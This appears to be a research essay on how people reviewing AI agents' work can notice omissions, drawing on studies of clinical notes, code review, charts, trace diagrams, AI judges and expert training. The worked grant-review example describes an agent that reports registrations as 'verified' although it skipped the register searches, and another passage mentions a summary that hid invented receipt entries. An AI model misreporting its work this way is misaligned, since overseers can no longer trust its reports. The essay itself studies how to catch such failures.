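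Omissions would be the larger practical problem even if reviewers caught them as often as commission errors. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-drafted notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Suppose a set of notes contains 70 omissions and 30 commission errors, and reviewers catch 30% of each. They would miss 49 omissions and 21 commission errors. To miss only 21 omissions as well, they would have to catch 70% of them.

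### Expertise and expectancies

None of the four studies tests whether knowing what to expect helps a reviewer notice what is missing.

| Study | Did it compare levels of subject expertise? | Did it record what reviewers expected beforehand? | Did it separate omissions from commission errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | No comparison reported; all were physicians | Not reported | Partly; one of the four errors was both |
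| Bedi and colleagues | No comparison reported; all were clinicians | Not reported | Yes; it measured detection of omissions |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Yes, by self-rated skill in Python | No | No |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | No | No | No |

The best evidence on expertise comes from the programmers. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that reviewers need to know the subject, and that regularly delegating work to an agent is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

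There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they had rated their own skill. The measure also combined noticing a defect with fixing it, so advanced programmers may have fixed more defects because they knew what the code should do, could read it faster, or could repair the problems they saw. One participant said they understood the expected output but not all of the code, and accepted the code after running tests. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident, so they had little reason to ask someone else to check.

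The physicians were all practising doctors, yet most let through a reply that missed textbook signs of a dangerous illness, so expertise is not enough to ensure that reviewers catch omissions. Like the radiologists who overlooked the missing collarbone, they presumably had the relevant knowledge but did not use it on the case. The study can't show whether their training helped, because no one without medical training reviewed the same drafts. A small comparison between experts and novices could answer that, but it would need several omissions and commission errors of similar difficulty.

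It would also need to record what reviewers expect before they see the work. One participant noticed the missing test and another noticed the unchecked reviewers, and both seem to have used an expectancy much as the plastics-factory commander did. But researchers know about these expectancies only because the participants mentioned them when explaining the errors they found. Other participants may have had the same expectancies and missed the errors.

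## What helps a reviewer notice what is missing?

The participants who noticed a missing test or an unchecked reviewer already had something specific to compare the agent's work with. Other reviewers need another source for their expectancies. In two short articles about noticing events that didn't happen, Klein advised readers to be experienced and to have an active, curious mindset. In *Missing Pieces*, van Gelder wrote that the articles lacked any great insight. He objected that Klein had explained very little about how experience or such a mindset helps, or how to acquire them. He thought "an active curious mindset" was little more than another name for the ability to notice things.

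The objection is a fair criticism of the advice about curiosity, which doesn't tell anyone what to look for. Experience supplies expectancies, as it did for the plastics-factory commander, but someone who has to review an agent's report today can't first acquire 20 years of experience. The remedies below are quicker ways to give a reviewer an expectancy, or at least a reason to form one.

### Asking what is missing

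The easiest remedy is to ask a question. Ben Shoshan and colleagues tested one such question on 100 adults from an online panel, who looked at bar charts about energy production, income and political regimes. Each chart compared real places with an invented one, E1, which had nearly everything in one category and little or nothing in others. In the energy chart, for example, E1 depended heavily on gas and was the only country without hydropower, which one participant noticed.

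Participants first answered an open question about how E1 compared with what they saw. They then saw the same charts again and answered a second question, about what they would expect to see in E1 that appeared to be "missing or notably minimal". The table shows how often their answers mentioned an absence.

| What the chart showed beside E1 | Before the prompt | After the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A world average | 31% | 88% |
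| Two or three real places | 50% | 91% |

The prompt probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much. Everyone answered the open question first, so the second answers also benefited from another look at the same charts. The open question also didn't ask about absences, and some people may have noticed one without thinking it worth writing down. The lower figures may therefore understate how often people noticed an absence.

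The scoring is also generous. An AI model was told to judge whether each answer conveyed that something was missing, so an answer could count without naming a category that was really missing from the chart. A linguist who checked 120 answers mostly agreed with the model's judgments.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that every chart had something missing, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. A few people who saw the prompt complained about things like data labels or the lack of a country name. If some charts had been complete, the prompt might have led many people to find fault with those too.

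In one experiment, Fox and colleagues gave AI judges (models that check another model's work) transcripts of medical consultations and notes written from them. When they asked one judge only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, it flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission and 8.9% of the complete ones. When they also asked whether anything important was missing, it flagged 40.3% and 31.8%. The judge caught about four times as many incomplete notes, but it was still only about 1.3 times as likely to flag an incomplete note as a complete one.

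False alarms don't always rise. Another judge's detection rate rose from 13.1% to 25.6% when its prompt included an instruction to report omissions, while its false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. People may respond differently from either model, and only a test that includes complete work can show how a prompt affects their false-alarm rate.

### Examples or an average?

Ben Shoshan and colleagues assigned people at random to the two kinds of chart, so comparing the charts gives better evidence than comparing responses before and after the prompt. Before the prompt, 50% of people who saw two or three real places mentioned an absence, compared with 31% of those who saw a world average. The researchers' explanation is that examples make viewers work out what a typical place has, whereas an average encourages them to compare one bar with another.

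That explanation fits the data-frame account, but the experiment didn't record what people expected. Several real places may have given people more chances to spot a bar that E1 lacked. The difference was clear only for energy (58% versus 28%). The smaller differences for income and political regimes could be chance. The statistical test for the combined figures treats each person's three answers as if they came from three people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

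The experiment suggests showing reviewers of an agent's work two or three good reports on similar tasks, instead of a description of what reports usually contain. This is an inference, because the experiment used charts, not reports. The approach would also depend on the quality of the examples. If none of them mentioned files the agent hadn't read, a reviewer would learn that good reports don't mention such files.

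### Showing what the agent did

A clearer view of the agent's process can also help a reviewer. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, a tool that turns the record of an agent's actions into a diagram. Each box is a step, and lines show how data passed from one step to the next. The user can click on a box to see the step's input and output, and can run the step again.

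Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed completed tasks, such as screening three CVs for a job, with and without the diagram. The diagram helped them understand what the agent had done and detect errors. It also encouraged them to examine the process as well as the output. Their checks still succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence.

The improvement in error detection doesn't show that the diagram helped people notice skipped steps in particular, because it covers things that were wrong as well as things that were missing. In two of the five review tasks, the user's prompt left out a requirement or stated it wrongly. In the other three, the agent had misunderstood an instruction or failed to follow it. Every task contained an error, so the study also can't show whether the diagram made people more suspicious of sound work.

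A diagram of what an agent did has no box for a step it skipped. One of the tasks was to take a set of customer reviews, remove those already in a spreadsheet, classify the rest as positive or negative, and add them to the spreadsheet. If the agent never removed the duplicates, the diagram would show it reading, classifying and adding the reviews, which looks like a sensible process. A user would have to expect a box for removing duplicates to notice that it was missing.

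The user can form that expectation by comparing the diagram with the prompt. But if the prompt fails to mention duplicates, the two will match, and only someone who remembers the purpose of the task can notice the gap. This may be one reason comparing several sources mattered so much.

A diagram can also be wrong. An AI model draws it from the trace and the user's prompt, so it could include a step that the user requested but the agent never took. Wu and colleagues guard against this by limiting the model to operations that match actions in the trace. Other summaries may lack this protection. The summary in Wang and colleagues' study, for example, gave no sign of the invented receipt entries.

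Better displays don't reliably improve reviews, either. For example, the redesigned trace that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested didn't help people reject more wrong answers.

### Listing what should be there

A list gives a reviewer specific things to look for. Research on AI models shows fairly clearly why this can work better than asking in general what is missing.

*AbsenceBench* (Fox et al., 2025) tested whether language models could find changes when given both an original document and an edited copy. The models scored between 86% and 99.5% at finding insertions, depending on the type of text, but their scores fell by 56.9% on average when they had to find deletions. They recovered much of this loss when a marker showed where each deletion was.

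The markers worked like the box for the neighbouring ship's answer on the officer's form, because a reader can see a blank box. A company could do the same by requiring every agent report to have a section headed "Files not read", but someone has to think of that heading beforehand. If a report has no such section, a reviewer can't mark the gap unless she already knows about it.

The clinical notes were a harder test, because a note is much shorter than the consultation and can acceptably leave out many things. Fox and colleagues took complete notes and made 500 flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of an ordinary AI judge scored the complete note higher than the flawed copy 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered. When a fact had been removed, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

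Rewording the prompt, using software to improve it and asking the judge eight times made little difference. Two other methods worked better, and both replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with a list of facts to check. In the first, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and each fact is graded by how serious it would be to omit it. A judge then decides whether each fact is in the note. In the second, a single prompt tells a model to list the facts and then check them, and the model has enough computing time to do both.

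| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that the method flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What a flag tells the reader | The missing fact and how serious it is | A score below 10 out of 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

These methods are better at finding omissions than at ruling them out. Suppose 30 of 100 notes have an omission. At the rates in the table, the first method would flag about seven of them and two complete notes, so roughly four in five flags would be right. But it would pass the other 23 incomplete notes along with 68 complete ones. A note that passed would still have a 25% chance of containing an omission, compared with 30% before the check.

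Having the list accounted for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge ordered the pairs correctly 57% of the time. When Fox and colleagues gave it a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, it reached 63% in a single run. When a judge had to give a separate verdict on each fact, it reached 79%. One missing fact out of about 38 hardly changes an overall impression, but it is obvious when each fact has its own verdict. By the same reasoning, a human reviewer might gain little from reading a checklist and then deciding that the report seems fine, and would probably do better to mark each item as present or absent.

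That last step is an inference from machines to people. The evidence on people is more limited but suggests the same conclusion. Clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues found more omissions when a tool marked the source sentences that seemed to be missing from a summary. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rejected more wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions than with other summaries, though on different tasks.

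Fox and his co-authors have a stake in the result. They work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed the method that uses separate steps. Fox himself, a physician, reviewed ten disagreements between that method and an ordinary judge, and he sided with the method in all ten. He didn't know which judgment came from which, and the team has released its data and prompts, so others can check the work.

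### What a list costs

Both methods almost always missed the problem when a fact was absent from its proper place but remained elsewhere in the note. In one example, the examination section no longer recorded a finding that the doctor's conclusions still referred to. The first method flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the second flagged four. A hurried reader might miss the remaining mention, which was nearly always under another heading, though one could argue that the judges were right to pass these notes because the information was still there.

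An agent's report could mislead a human reviewer in a similar way. If her list includes "checked the scans" and the report's introduction mentions that the company asked for this check, she might tick the item off even if the agent never did it. Her list should therefore include both what evidence to look for and where it should appear.

Longer lists also produce more false alarms. A simple method that checked about 62 facts per consultation, and expected to find them all, flagged 98.7% of complete notes. If a reviewer wrongly marks an item as missing only 2% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she will raise at least one false alarm in about 10% of complete reports with a five-item list and about 55% with a 40-item list.

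Grading the items by importance reduces the problem. Fox and colleagues' first method flagged a note only if a critical fact was missing. When they extended it to less important facts, it caught 59% of the flawed notes but wrongly flagged 36% of the complete ones.

Real notes were even harder, because they leave out more than the complete notes used in the test. On notes from commercial products, the method with separate steps flagged 22% of those that an earlier check had cleared, and the single prompt flagged 44%. Some of these flags may have been real omissions that the earlier check missed. Either way, someone who adopts a list needs to try it on ordinary work before deciding what counts as an alarm.

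A shorter checklist leaves more out. An AI judge using a checklist of about 25 items ordered 65% of the omission pairs correctly, barely more than the best ordinary judge. The pruned fault tree study suggests that a list can also make even people who know the subject as well as the mechanics did less likely to think of what isn't on it.

A list of what a report should contain is also little help in finding content that is wrong or doesn't belong. The method with separate steps did worse than every ordinary judge at telling complete notes from notes with added or altered facts. A reviewer who works through a list of expected steps still has to read the report for errors.

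### Can another AI supply the expectancy?

The lists in the clinical study came from transcripts, which contained everything the notes might need. Much of the work people give to agents has no such source. One example is the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a particular software project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied reviews of these files.

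The study covered 2,870 proposed changes to such files. Human reviewers raised missing content, such as a rule or prerequisite the agent would need, in 24.6% of their comments, and AI reviewers in only 5.4%. The AI reviewers commented more often on spelling, formatting and layout, which made up 19% of their comments and under 3% of the humans'.

That difference might reflect what people had set the AI reviewers up to do. So the researchers also gave three coding agents the full contents of each project and had them review the same changes. Of the 648 valid concerns that human reviewers had raised about missing content, the best agent raised 27 (4%) and the worst raised five.

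Agents received no credit in this test for finding a genuine gap that no human had mentioned, so their rate on all omissions could be higher. They also ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have overtaken, and almost a third of one agent's reviews were only about a sentence long. But the concerns they missed weren't trivial, since the people who had proposed the changes acted on 71% of those that all three agents missed.

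Human review was unreliable, since nobody really reviewed the instructions for more than 70% of the changes. When people did review them, they seem to have used knowledge of the project that no single file contained. An AI can probably help list the explicit requirements in a set of instructions, but these results give little reason to rely on it to notice what is missing.

### Training people to see what experts see

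Training might give people some of an expert's expectations without the years of experience. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) evaluated a method that Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised to train firefighters. A trainee reads an account of a difficult situation. The account pauses at several decision points, where he ranks a few options, such as actions to take or cues to watch, and writes down his reasons. He then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and writes down what they noticed that he had not.

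This is a more definite answer to van Gelder than the advice to be curious. It also gives trainees feedback on what they missed, which reviewers of finished work rarely get.

In the first evaluation, about 60 Marines spent about three hours working through four situations involving foreign civilians. Half of them saw the experts' answers. In that group, Marines' first choices matched the experts' on 46% of decisions in the first situation and 59% in the last. The other group finished at 44%. Klein and Borders describe this as a 28% advantage, but their averages give 34%. The standardised effect size was 0.63, so if scores were normally distributed, the average Marine who saw the answers did better than roughly 74% of those who did not. However, eight of the 29 Marines who saw the answers got worse.

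In the second evaluation, 30 Army officers used tablets and finished in an average of 47 minutes. Their agreement with the experts rose from 48% to 58%, an effect size of 0.38, but the evaluation had no comparison group. Hintze had earlier found that new fire lieutenants who saw experts' answers scored 86.9 on their final exercise, compared with 73.6 for those who didn't, but he didn't take their starting scores into account.

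These results show that people can learn in a few hours to agree with a panel of experts, but it is less certain that the panel was right. The researchers recruited eight experts for the military exercises, then excluded five because their answers didn't fit the approach the training was meant to teach, which was to win civilians' trust. They also didn't measure performance on the job, and both worked for companies that may have had a stake in the result. Borders worked for ShadowBox itself.

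The main weakness of this training for noticing absences is that trainees chose from a list. Someone who ranks "no sign of the village elders" as the most important of five cues hasn't had to notice their absence himself. A version for people who review agents' work could use reports with known omissions. Trainees would write down what they thought was missing, then compare their answers with an expert's. Some of the reports would have to be complete, or the training would reward people for always finding fault. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing which ones they had missed, which gives some reason to think this could work.

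### Writing down the steps before opening the report

A reviewer without a ready-made list can write one. Suppose a foundation receives 60 grant applications and asks an agent to check that each applicant is a registered charity, has an income below £500,000 and applied by the deadline. Before opening the agent's report, the reviewer lists the steps she expects the agent to take and the evidence each step should leave.

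| Expected step | What it should leave behind |
|---|---|
| Open every application | 60 opened files in the trace |
| Look up each applicant in the charity register | 60 searches in the trace, and probably a few lapsed registrations |
| Take each charity's income from its accounts | 60 figures, and probably a few applications without accounts |
| Compare each submission date with the deadline | Some late applications |

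According to the report, all registrations were "verified", 41 applicants are eligible, and 19 are ineligible, 12 because their income is too high and seven because they applied late. The numbers add up, and the report has a sentence on every requirement. A reviewer who read the report first could easily accept it.

The reviewer expected a few of the 60 applicants to have lapsed registrations, but the report mentions none. If 5% of applicants usually have one, and an agent that searched the register would report every one, the chance of it reporting none is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. An agent that never searched the register would report none every time, so a report with none is about 22 times as likely if the agent skipped the searches. The reviewer opens the trace and finds no searches. The agent had only checked that each form contained a charity number.

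Her list also leads her to spend ten minutes on a false alarm. She expected a few applications without accounts, and the report mentions none of those either. She then discovers that the online form won't accept an application unless the accounts are attached, so she can remove the item from next year's list.

The list doesn't help her with a problem she hadn't thought of. Two of the eligible applications come from the same charity under different names, and nothing in her table concerns duplicates. A premortem, another of Klein's methods, might have helped. In this form of counterfactual thinking, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down the reasons, normally before the work begins. If she had imagined the foundation having to cancel a grant in embarrassment, she might have thought of paying the same charity twice. She could then have added a check for duplicates to both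 her list and the agent's instructions.

The case for writing the list first is an inference from the studies of charts, clinical notes and AI advice. The order matters because a reviewer who reads the report first may list the steps that the agent described, and then find that none of them is missing. To test this, researchers could have some reviewers write their lists before reading a report and others afterwards, using complete reports as well as ones with skipped steps. They would need to compare false alarms as well as catches, because a reviewer who has just listed 20 things to look for may be reluctant to conclude that they are all there.
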